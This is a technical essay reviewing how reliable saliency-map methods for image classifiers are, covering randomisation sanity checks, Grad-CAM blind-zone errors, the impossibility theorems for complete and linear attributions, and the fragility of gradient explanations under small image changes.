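In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel and leave only noise, which is correct for a random network. Guided Backprop discards the negative weights, so nothing cancels and the result is a rescaled copy of the patch. Choosing another class changes the output weights but not the average of their positive part, so the copy looks almost the same for every class. For 3 by 3 pixel filters in three colours, on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

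Deconvolution produces only noise in this simple network. It starts to copy the picture once the network includes max-pooling, a common layer that passes on only the largest response in each small area.

A trained network's first-layer filters respond mainly to edges. Patches without edges drop out of the copy, and what remains looks like a line drawing. Nie and colleagues checked this on VGG-16, an older 16-layer network. They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backprop map hardly changed, so it doesn't help explain why the label changed.

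This is explanation bias in the strict sense, always towards the edges of the picture, and adding more filters only makes the copy cleaner.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found related trouble in a wider family of methods. The best known is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. A popular setting counts only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long chain of such matrices pushes every starting point towards the same result. Here is an invented example with two neurons per layer, where each neuron passes 60 percent of its relevance straight down and 40 percent to the neighbour:

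| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

The product of the layers' matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^T$. Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^T v)\,c$, a multiple of the same vector $c$. The class then affects only the scale of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes this difference. On VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture differed by less than 0.0004 on maps scaled from 0 to 1.

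Sixt and colleagues found that the later layers made no difference to the maps of seven of the eight methods they analysed, including Guided Backprop and Deconvolution. The exception was DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other as they pass back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's maps also became insensitive to the later layers, which is good evidence that the missing negative values are the cause. However, LRP settings that give negative contributions enough weight to avoid the problem produce rather noisy maps.

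The matrix argument doesn't cover Guided Backprop, because setting negative signals to zero is not a matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers one theory for both groups, under milder assumptions.

### How much does the randomisation test settle?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A map for a random network may well do the same, because random filters also respond to pen strokes. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sound.

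They therefore designed tasks in which they knew which part of the image the network had to use. In one, each image contained a digit, and most also contained a rectangle or an empty circle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, both to 99 percent accuracy. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Both methods highlighted the espresso for the network trained on this task, and both photographs for an untrained one.

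These comparisons rest on example maps judged by eye, but they show that Guided Backprop's maps can depend on what a network has learned. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' theory, because training for the shape task probably changes which patches the filtering layers respond to, and a Guided Backprop map would reflect that change. Neither experiment compared maps for different classes in the same network, where the theory predicts no difference and Kavak and Wachinger found almost none. Guided Backprop can thus show roughly what a network's filters respond to, but not why the network chose one label over another.

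Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the way the test measures change. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly with the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of static have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test records a very large change. A method that returned pure noise would get an excellent score. Gradient maps look a lot like noise, so part of their success may be due to the measure.

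Randomising from the top also leaves much of a network's behaviour in place at first. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake's surface cannot affect the output, whatever the upper weights are. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals around each block of layers, and the class scores before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated. A faithful map should then change little. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

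That advice is sound, but Guided Backprop remains suspect because its map of the X-ray stayed the same when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues covered highly ranked regions with blurred patches and report that Guided Backprop and LRP clearly beat three gradient-based methods. However, several of them had helped to develop LRP, and another removal test, ROAR, had placed Guided Backprop below a random ranking. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, concluded from their experiments that existing evaluations carry implicit assumptions and don't compare saliency maps fairly. The near-identical cat and dog maps are harder to dismiss, because that comparison doesn't require randomising the network or removing pixels.

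### Heat where the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test but has another flaw. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) permanently cut the connections between the lower rows of VGG-16's last grids and the layers that choose the label, then trained the network on ImageNet. The bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, 24 percent of its area, therefore could not affect the output. The network still labelled 66.5 percent of test pictures correctly, compared with 71.5 percent without the cut.

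They then showed it pictures with two objects of the same class, one of them in the blind zone, and measured how strong the heat in the blind zone was relative to the whole map. On their scale, an even map would score about 49 and a correct one 0. Grad-CAM scored about 22 on both picture sets. Of the six other variants that lit up the blind zone, five scored between 18 and 33, and EigenCAM scored above 50. Only HiResCAM scored 0. A user would have little reason to suspect the map, because the misplaced heat can fall on a real object of the right class.

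Grad-CAM can highlight places the network can't use because it averages the gradients over each grid and applies that single weight to every cell. Suppose a grid has two cells, both with an activation of 3, and the gradient is 0.4 in the upper cell and 0 in the lower cell, which the network can't use. The average gradient is 0.2, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a score of 0.6. HiResCAM multiplies activation and gradient cell by cell, so the upper cell scores 1.2 and the lower cell scores 0.

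Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to make this error on an untrained network that doesn't use half of the picture. If the network has more than 20 filters and a single layer after them, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the picture isn't black, including in the unused half. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, which is why they ran the experiment.

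How much this matters depends on the network's design. Many newer networks, such as ResNet-50, average each of the last grids and then apply one layer of weights. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a grid, so averaging it loses no information, and Grad-CAM ranks the cells exactly as HiResCAM does. The risk is in networks like VGG-16, whose later layers can treat different parts of a grid differently.

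### Two identical classifiers with different heatmaps

A method can also react to something that makes no difference to the classifier. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same constant $m$ to every picture in a dataset and corrected for it inside the network. A neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. Changing $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift exactly:

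$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for another. The two networks give the same output for every picture and have the same weights and gradients. Other pairs of networks make the same predictions with different gradients, which is a separate problem.

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0) is enough to show what happens when $m = -1$ for every pixel:

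| | Original values | Shifted values |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) | (−0.5, −0.8, −0.1) |
| Constant $b$ | 0 | 1 |
| Class score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1.0, −0.2, 0) | (−1.0, 0.8, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (1.0, −0.2, 0) | (−1.0, 0.8, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (1.0, −0.2, 0) | (1.0, −0.2, 0) |

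The pixel that counted most in favour of the class now counts most against it, although the classifier still behaves the same way. On the digits, gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros all failed this way. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged. Guided Backprop passed because its maps here depend only on things the two networks share. The same method can therefore do well on this test and badly on the randomisation test.

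A black baseline works in the table because black moves from 0 to −1 along with the picture. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. They also used a hand-drawn cat to design a shift to make the gradient-times-input map of a digit show the cat.

Much of this is avoidable for Integrated Gradients. With values from −1 to 0, a baseline of zeros is a white picture, so the map correctly shows a different comparison, between the digit and white. Shifting the baseline by the same $m$ as the pictures restores the original map, even with the checkerboard, because $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$. Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline and always uses zero as its reference, whatever zero represents in the data.

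### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Choosing a sensible baseline doesn't remove every problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for all methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the classifier's output for the picture minus its output for the baseline (or its average output, if there are many baselines). It is linear if, whenever a classifier is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's score depends only on that pixel's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their supporters often cite as advantages.

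The theorem concerns a person who looks at the scores and must choose between two claims about how the classifier behaves near the picture. One claim might be that brightening pixel $j$ raises the output, and the other that it lowers it. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable classifier. For any rule that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method,

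$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss is right 50 percent of the time in each case, which reaches this limit. A rule that is right 90 percent of the time in one case can be right at most 10 percent of the time in the other.

The proof assumes that the pixel can vary around its current value and that at least some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks are rich enough unless they are very small.

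A classifier with a single pixel shows why the theorem holds. Let the pixel have the value 0.5 and the baseline be 0. Completeness fixes the score at $f(0.5) - f(0)$, whatever else the method does. Compare two classifiers:

- $f(x) = x$, which rises everywhere.
- A classifier that rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.6 at $x = 0.4$, and then falls as $1 - x$.

Both functions give 0.5 at the picture and 0 at the baseline, so the pixel's score is 0.5 for each. Yet brightening the pixel slightly raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. Changing the function far from the picture can produce any combination of score and local behaviour, and linearity extends the construction to pictures with many pixels.

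The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, and it describes the worst case, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once. SHAP may be informative about a particular trained network, but a user can't tell from the scores alone whether it is. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, in one very simple family of curves, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of randomly drawn cases, so failures aren't confined to rare examples.

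Their experiments on images provide weaker evidence. They trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images, then tested whether explanation methods could show if changing one pixel would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to that pixel. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, but so did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. A single pixel hardly affects most image classifiers, and few people use a heatmap to learn about one pixel. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments didn't test any.

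Some questions remain answerable. For a small enough change to a pixel, the gradient distinguishes perfectly between a classifier that reacts and one that doesn't, while complete and linear methods can still fail because their scores also depend on the distant baseline. For larger changes, one can simply run the classifier many times. Suppose its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input, and the question is whether altering a pixel by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Trying $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and finds a real effect with probability

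$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the classifier find an effect of one pixel 92 percent of the time. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, exceeding 90 percent for a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A hospital could never try every way of altering a watermark of several thousand pixels. To find out only whether the diagnosis changes when clean background replaces the watermark, it needs two runs and no heatmap.

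## Why can a tiny change to the image produce a different explanation?

The input gradient passes the randomisation test that Guided Backprop fails, but it can still produce very different heatmaps for two photographs that look identical to people and get the same label from the classifier.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an image's explanation fragile if there is a second image that looks the same and gets the same label but has a substantially different explanation. One such image is enough, so fragility describes the worst case for explanations, as adversarial robustness does for labels.

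### How far the heatmaps move

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network of filtering layers, classified correctly. They computed maps with input gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, ignoring the signs of the scores. They then looked for the changes to each photograph that would alter its map the most without changing the label. No pixel value could move by more than a set limit, such as 8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

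Even random changes to the image altered the maps. When every pixel value went up or down by 8 at random, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 percent on average, for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a picture with 50,000 pixels would overlap by about 2 percent. The overlap figure exaggerates how different the maps look, because a bright speck that moves by one pixel no longer counts as a match. The team also measured how far each map's centre of mass moved, which agreed best with their own impression of the maps. By that measure, random changes left the overall shape largely intact.

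Deliberately chosen changes altered the maps much more. The team sought changes that lowered the scores of the pixels originally ranked highest, moved the map's centre of mass, or concentrated the heat in a region picked in advance. In one example, the heat moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the label remained "trailer truck". The network's confidence didn't change significantly in these tests. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, and maps of the small CIFAR-10 pictures were more stable than maps of ImageNet photographs.

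Influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training pictures that mattered most to it, have the same problem as heatmaps. In a test with 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five after a chosen change of size 8 to the photograph.

Dombrowski and colleagues set themselves the harder goal of giving a picture a heatmap chosen in advance. They also required the probabilities of all the classes to stay nearly the same, not just the label. They tested six methods: input gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, LRP and PatternAttribution (which weights the backward signal by patterns learned from data). For each method, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs, using the heatmap of another random photograph as the target.

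For all six methods, the new maps on VGG-16 closely resembled their targets. No label changed, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. In one example, the heatmap showed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The team got comparable results for gradient maps on three other networks and for LRP on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues' changes to a panda image had left its Guided Backprop map almost the same, but they had been trying to change the label, not the map.

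*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) found similar instability in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. On ImageNet, class probabilities moved by at most 0.004, but the overlap between the top regions of the old and new heatmaps was only 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means identical.

### Why the gradient changes

The gradient is the slope of the class score, so it changes wherever the score curves. The Hessian $H$, a table of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small enough change $\delta$ to the picture,

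$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

For a linear classifier, $H$ is zero and every picture has the same gradient map. Fragile gradient maps therefore require a classifier that isn't linear. The simplest is a single unit that passes a weighted sum through a curved function, $S = g(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$. For this case, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the limit

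$$\lVert \nabla S(x') - \nabla S(x) \rVert \le \max|g''| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The size of the weights appears twice, because the weights convert a change in the image into a change in the sum and because the gradient is a multiple of $w$. The factor $\max|g''|$ is the maximum curvature of $g$.

Ghorbani and colleagues use the same one-unit classifier to explain why having many pixels makes matters worse. Relative to its original value, each pixel's gradient changes by about

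$$(w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Suppose $\delta$ changes each of $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$, with the same sign as that pixel's weight, so that every contribution to $w \cdot \delta$ is positive. If the weights are equal in size and $w$ has length 1, each weight has size $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the total is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the total is typically about $\epsilon$ in size, whatever the number of pixels. The chosen change is therefore about $\sqrt{d}$ times as effective as a random one of the same size, which is about 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour picture (150,528 values) and 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture (3,072 values). This is consistent with the greater stability of the CIFAR-10 maps, although that comparison also involved a different network.

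The one-unit classifier can't explain the experiments by itself, however. All its gradients change by the same proportion, so a heatmap rescaled for display wouldn't change at all. To alter the pattern, a network needs at least two units with different weights. If $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, the gradient is

$$\sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$$

The explanation is a mixture of the filters $w_j$, and a small change to the image can strengthen one filter in the mixture while weakening another.

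With a second unit, the explanation can also change a great deal while the score hardly changes. With one unit, the change to the image that disturbs the gradient most also disturbs the score most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this is generally not true in a two-layer network. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, they also measured the angle between the direction that most disturbs the explanation and the direction that most disturbs the score, and concluded that the two can be at right angles.

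### A heatmap that flips between two pixels

Suppose a classifier's score is the value of the brighter of two pixels, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. A ReLU network can compute this exactly, as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (0.51, 0.50) the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only the first pixel affects the maximum. At (0.50, 0.51) the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each pixel by just 0.01 therefore moves all the heat in a gradient heatmap from the first pixel to the second.

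The Hessian formula predicts no change here, because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and the second derivatives on each piece are zero. The gradient stays constant until the image crosses a kink, in this case the line $x_1 = x_2$, and then it jumps.

To study the jump with calculus, one can replace ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

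The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the bend and the closer softplus comes to ReLU. In the smooth version of the two-pixel classifier, the first pixel's share of the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)}}$$

and the second pixel gets the rest. The table follows this share from one picture to the other and compares the change with the Hessian's prediction:

| $\beta$ | Output for both pictures | Share at (0.51, 0.50) | Share at (0.50, 0.51) | Actual change | Change predicted by the Hessian |
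|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.574 | 0.525 | 0.475 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 100 | 0.513 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −0.462 | −0.393 |
| 1000 | 0.510 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.9999 | −0.0009 |

At $\beta = 10$ the prediction is accurate. At $\beta = 1000$ it misses nearly the whole change, because the function is almost straight at the starting point and bends slightly further on. The Hessian at an image therefore explains how the gradient changes in a smooth network. In a ReLU network, the change depends on how close the nearest kinks are and how much the slope changes across them.

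The steady heatmap at $\beta = 10$ also comes from a slightly different classifier, which outputs 0.574 where the original outputs 0.51. This difference matters whenever smoothing is used to repair fragile maps.

### A limit on how fast the gradient can turn

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a theorem that extends this idea to deep networks. All the images to which a network gives the same score form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. In the two-pixel example, the "surface" for a score of 0.51 is two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (0.51, 0.51), and the gradient turns by 90 degrees at that corner. In general, if a small step along the surface turns the gradient a lot, the surface must be sharply curved.

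Let $n(x)$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1. For a softplus network and two nearby pictures $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score, they proved that

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two pictures, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient stays above a minimum length nearby and that this part of the surface is in one piece.

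The factor $\beta$ comes from the softplus function, whose slope rises from 0 to 1 by at most $\beta/4$ per unit of input. This limits the second derivatives of the whole network, and therefore the curvature of the surface. Adding up the curvature along the route gives a limit on how far the gradient can turn.

Two almost identical pictures can still be far apart along the surface. In the two-pixel example, the route around the corner is 0.020 long and the straight line is 0.014. This difference could be far larger in a deep network, and the bound would then allow very different maps for pictures that look the same.

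As $\beta$ grows, softplus turns into ReLU and the bound becomes infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing for ordinary ReLU networks. It also doesn't prove that they are fragile, because an upper bound only limits how large a change could be. The evidence that large changes happen comes from the experiments. The bound may also be loose for smooth networks, since $C$ multiplies the weight sizes of all the layers, and Ghorbani and colleagues caution that bounds of this type are rarely tight. The proof covers only the gradient, but Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar for methods like LRP, because those maps changed just as easily in their tests.

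### Does an unstable map misreport the classifier?

The gradient maps are correct both before and after the change, since each measures the network's sensitivity at one exact picture. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the maps to a real difference in the network's sensitivity at the two pictures. The two-pixel example supports this. At (0.51, 0.50), slightly brightening the first pixel raises the output, while slightly brightening the second does nothing. At (0.50, 0.51), the reverse is true.

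Other methods applied to the same classifier range from completely unstable to almost constant:

| Method | Scores at (0.51, 0.50) | Scores at (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients from black | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |
| Occlusion with black | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| SHAP with black for "hidden" | (0.26, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.26) |

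Integrated Gradients flips even though it averages many gradients, because the same pixel is brighter at every step from black to the picture. The occlusion scores barely change, but a heatmap that rescales them for display would also flip. The SHAP scores stay steady because SHAP also measures the effect of revealing each pixel alone, and either pixel alone brings the output to at least 0.50. As with the capped sum, every score is correct for the quantity its method measures.

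Stability and faithfulness are therefore separate quantities, and the literature has separate measures for them. Sarpong and Commey describe two that have become standard. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation $\phi$ within a given distance of the picture. Infidelity tests whether the explanation predicts what happens to the output when a random change $I$ is subtracted from the picture:

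$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

In the two-pixel example, a map that always gives (0.5, 0.5) has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible score. The gradient's max-sensitivity is 1.41 once the distance is large enough to include the other picture. But if each pixel at (0.51, 0.50) randomly rises or falls by 0.004, the gradient predicts every change in the output exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while the constant map is off by 0.004 half the time.

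The result reverses if the test blacks out one whole pixel at a time. The gradient predicts that blacking out the first pixel will lower the score by 0.51, but the actual drop is 0.01. The gradient's infidelity is 0.125, compared with 0.061 for the constant map. The unstable gradient map is thus more faithful than the constant map for small changes and less faithful for large ones, though its max-sensitivity is the same in both tests.

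Tests on real networks also suggest that stability is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) compared heatmaps before and after an attack on the picture and reported that the overlap of their top 1,000 pixels was unrelated to how faithful the maps were. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method they tested but the least faithful. It was less faithful than Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which were less stable. The exact order of the methods is uncertain because the faithfulness test hides random sets of pixels, which produces pictures unlike those the network was trained on.

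### Does the same output mean the same reasons?

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a network's reasons can change even when its label does not. They therefore reject the usual argument for treating instability as proof of a bad explanation, which assumes that the same label must have the same reasons behind it. A network reduces a long calculation to one of a handful of possible labels. With two labels, even completely random reasoning would give the same answer half the time.

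They tested the argument on text, using a system that showed which words it used. One part selects about 20 percent of the words in a film review, and a second part classifies the review as positive or negative from those words alone. The system was right 85.6 percent of the time. They then replaced up to 10 percent of the words with close synonyms, looking for the largest change in the selected words that left the classification the same. For 31.8 percent of the reviews, they found a version in which the system selected none of the words it had originally selected, or their synonyms. When they could replace 20 percent of the words, they found such a version for 50.5 percent of the reviews.

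An explanation that listed the same words for both versions of such a review would have been wrong. But the experiment is less direct evidence about heatmaps. Twenty percent of a short review may be only a few words, so the whole selection can change more easily than the evidence in a photograph. The component that selects the words also takes the whole review as input, so words outside the selection still influence the verdict indirectly.

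Dombrowski and colleagues kept all the class probabilities nearly constant, which partly answers the objection, but the processing inside the network could still have changed. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, measured such internal changes in vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. Adding text to a picture could leave the answer unchanged while moving the smallest model's internal representation almost as far as switching to an unrelated picture. But such text is plainly visible, and in most of their measurements slight shifts and crops moved the representation far less. The study shows that the same answer can come from different processing, but not that this happens whenever an invisible change to an image alters the heatmap.

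Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that the network contributes to rough gradient maps. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply their version of ReLU bends. They used small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and ten-class photographs at two sizes, with ten training runs for each. On average, a sharper bend produced more speckled gradient maps in all four cases. Smilkov and colleagues had been unable to rule out that the speckle is accurate, and this result suggests that much of it reflects the network. The result is about speckle within a single map, not the change between neighbouring pictures, but the sharp bends that produce the speckle also let the gradient change direction quickly as the picture changes.

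The defence that the map is correct at both pictures works for the input gradient because the gradient has an exact definition that anyone can check. Guided Backprop and LRP have no such independent quantity to match. Both can also give nearly the same map for different classes, so the changes in their maps can't be explained as accurate reports of the network's sensitivity. LIME and RISE add another kind of instability, which comes entirely from the method. They use random masks, so two runs on the same picture with the same network give slightly different maps.

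### Can a stability test separate the method from the network?

Several researchers have tried to build stability tests that don't count the network's behaviour against the explanation method. The usual tests assume that the model is smooth and can mislead when it isn't, according to *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023). *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes dividing the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the picture, the network's internal representations or its logits.

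In the two-pixel example, these options give very different results. The gradient map looks extremely unstable relative to the output, which doesn't change at all. The flip looks proportionate relative to the internal representation, because the ReLU inside the network falls from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100 percent. The internal comparison is more informative here, but it requires access to the network's layers.

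Kiourti and colleagues instead change which pictures count as neighbours. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value, and 85 percent of those with noise of up to 0.06. A test that uses such copies mostly measures the network's weakness. They therefore compare a picture only with others that have the same label and a similar logit for that label.

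They then ranked explanation methods on well-trained and deliberately undertrained networks. With an older stability measure, Integrated Gradients came last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the undertrained one. With the new measure, the ranking was the same on both networks.

A consistent ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that the network's influence has been removed. The team allowed the logit to differ by up to 5, and an increase of 5 multiplies the odds of the class by about 148 if the other logits stay the same. A tighter limit wouldn't solve the problem, since the two pictures in the max example have exactly the same output and the gradient still correctly flips.

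Some researchers still see a link between stability and faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover what a model really relies on, because without robustness, conflicting explanations of the same behaviour can coexist. The constant map shows that this doesn't always hold, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) also objects that consistent maps don't reveal how much their pixels matter to the model.

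The argument is stronger when we consider what people use heatmaps for. A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy wants to know which tissue led to the diagnosis, not how sensitive the network is to small changes around one exact set of 150,528 input values. If an invisible change to the scan makes the heatmap highlight different tissue, neither map is a safe guide to the biopsy, even if both show the gradients accurately.

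The doctor's technical staff could test whether the network's reasons changed by covering the first region with plausible healthy tissue in both scans and running the classifier again. If the diagnosis changes both times, the network needed that region in both scans, and the second map was misleading about it. If the diagnosis changes only for the first scan, the network's reliance on the region shifted. If it changes for neither, the network could reach the diagnosis without that region in both scans, just as the max classifier can reach its answer with either pixel alone.

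## Why do ordinary classifiers' gradients highlight irrelevant pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that a standard classifier's largest gradients often miss the pixels that hold the evidence for the label, although people often read gradient maps as showing those pixels. The largest gradients of adversarially trained classifiers marked them much more reliably. This is the most direct evidence that a classifier's fragility can make its explanations misleading.

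### Retraining on the top and the bottom pixels

Their test, DiffROAR, builds on ROAR, which retrains a network after removing the top-ranked pixels:

1. Train a network, and rank the pixels of every picture by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each picture, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent. Set the rest to zero.
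3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test pictures masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

If the new networks reach 60 percent accuracy on the top fifth of the pixels and 65 percent on the bottom fifth, DiffROAR is −5 points. A random ranking gives zero on average.

For standard ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for telling the classes apart than the pixels with the largest when less than 40 percent of the pixels remained. This was true on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes). For simpler networks without filtering layers, gradient rankings beat random rankings on photographs of house numbers but not on Fashion MNIST.

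Robust networks did much better on all four collections, and training against larger perturbations raised their scores further. When 10 percent of the pixels were kept on the house numbers, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than standard networks.

The negative scores don't appear in every architecture. With 20 percent of CIFAR-10 pixels kept, standard training gave about −5 points for DenseNet121, 2 for InceptionV3 and 1 for VGG11, while adversarial training gave about 15 for each. The evidence that robust networks do better is therefore stronger than the evidence that standard gradients rank pixels backwards.

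The result on CIFAR-10 stayed the same when Shah and colleagues filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, and when they changed the training settings. But DiffROAR shares two weaknesses with ROAR. The retrained networks may use different features, and the mask's shape can reveal the label. Leaving out the retraining didn't help, because the results then varied between network designs. A stronger test needs pictures in which the experimenter knows where the evidence is.

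### Pictures with a known irrelevant half

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains a square patch with two diagonals, whatever the label.

Standard and robust networks both labelled 99.99 percent of test pictures correctly. Setting the null block to zero left the predictions unchanged on almost every picture. Yet the gradient maps of standard networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

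The proposed explanation is feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one picture also highlights places where other pictures in the dataset have their evidence. To test this, the team made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. Standard networks trained on it had gradients that stayed on the digit, even though the same patch was still below it, so the patch alone doesn't cause the highlighting. These networks were right only about 55 percent of the time when the digit moved to the bottom, so they had hardly learned to recognise digits there.

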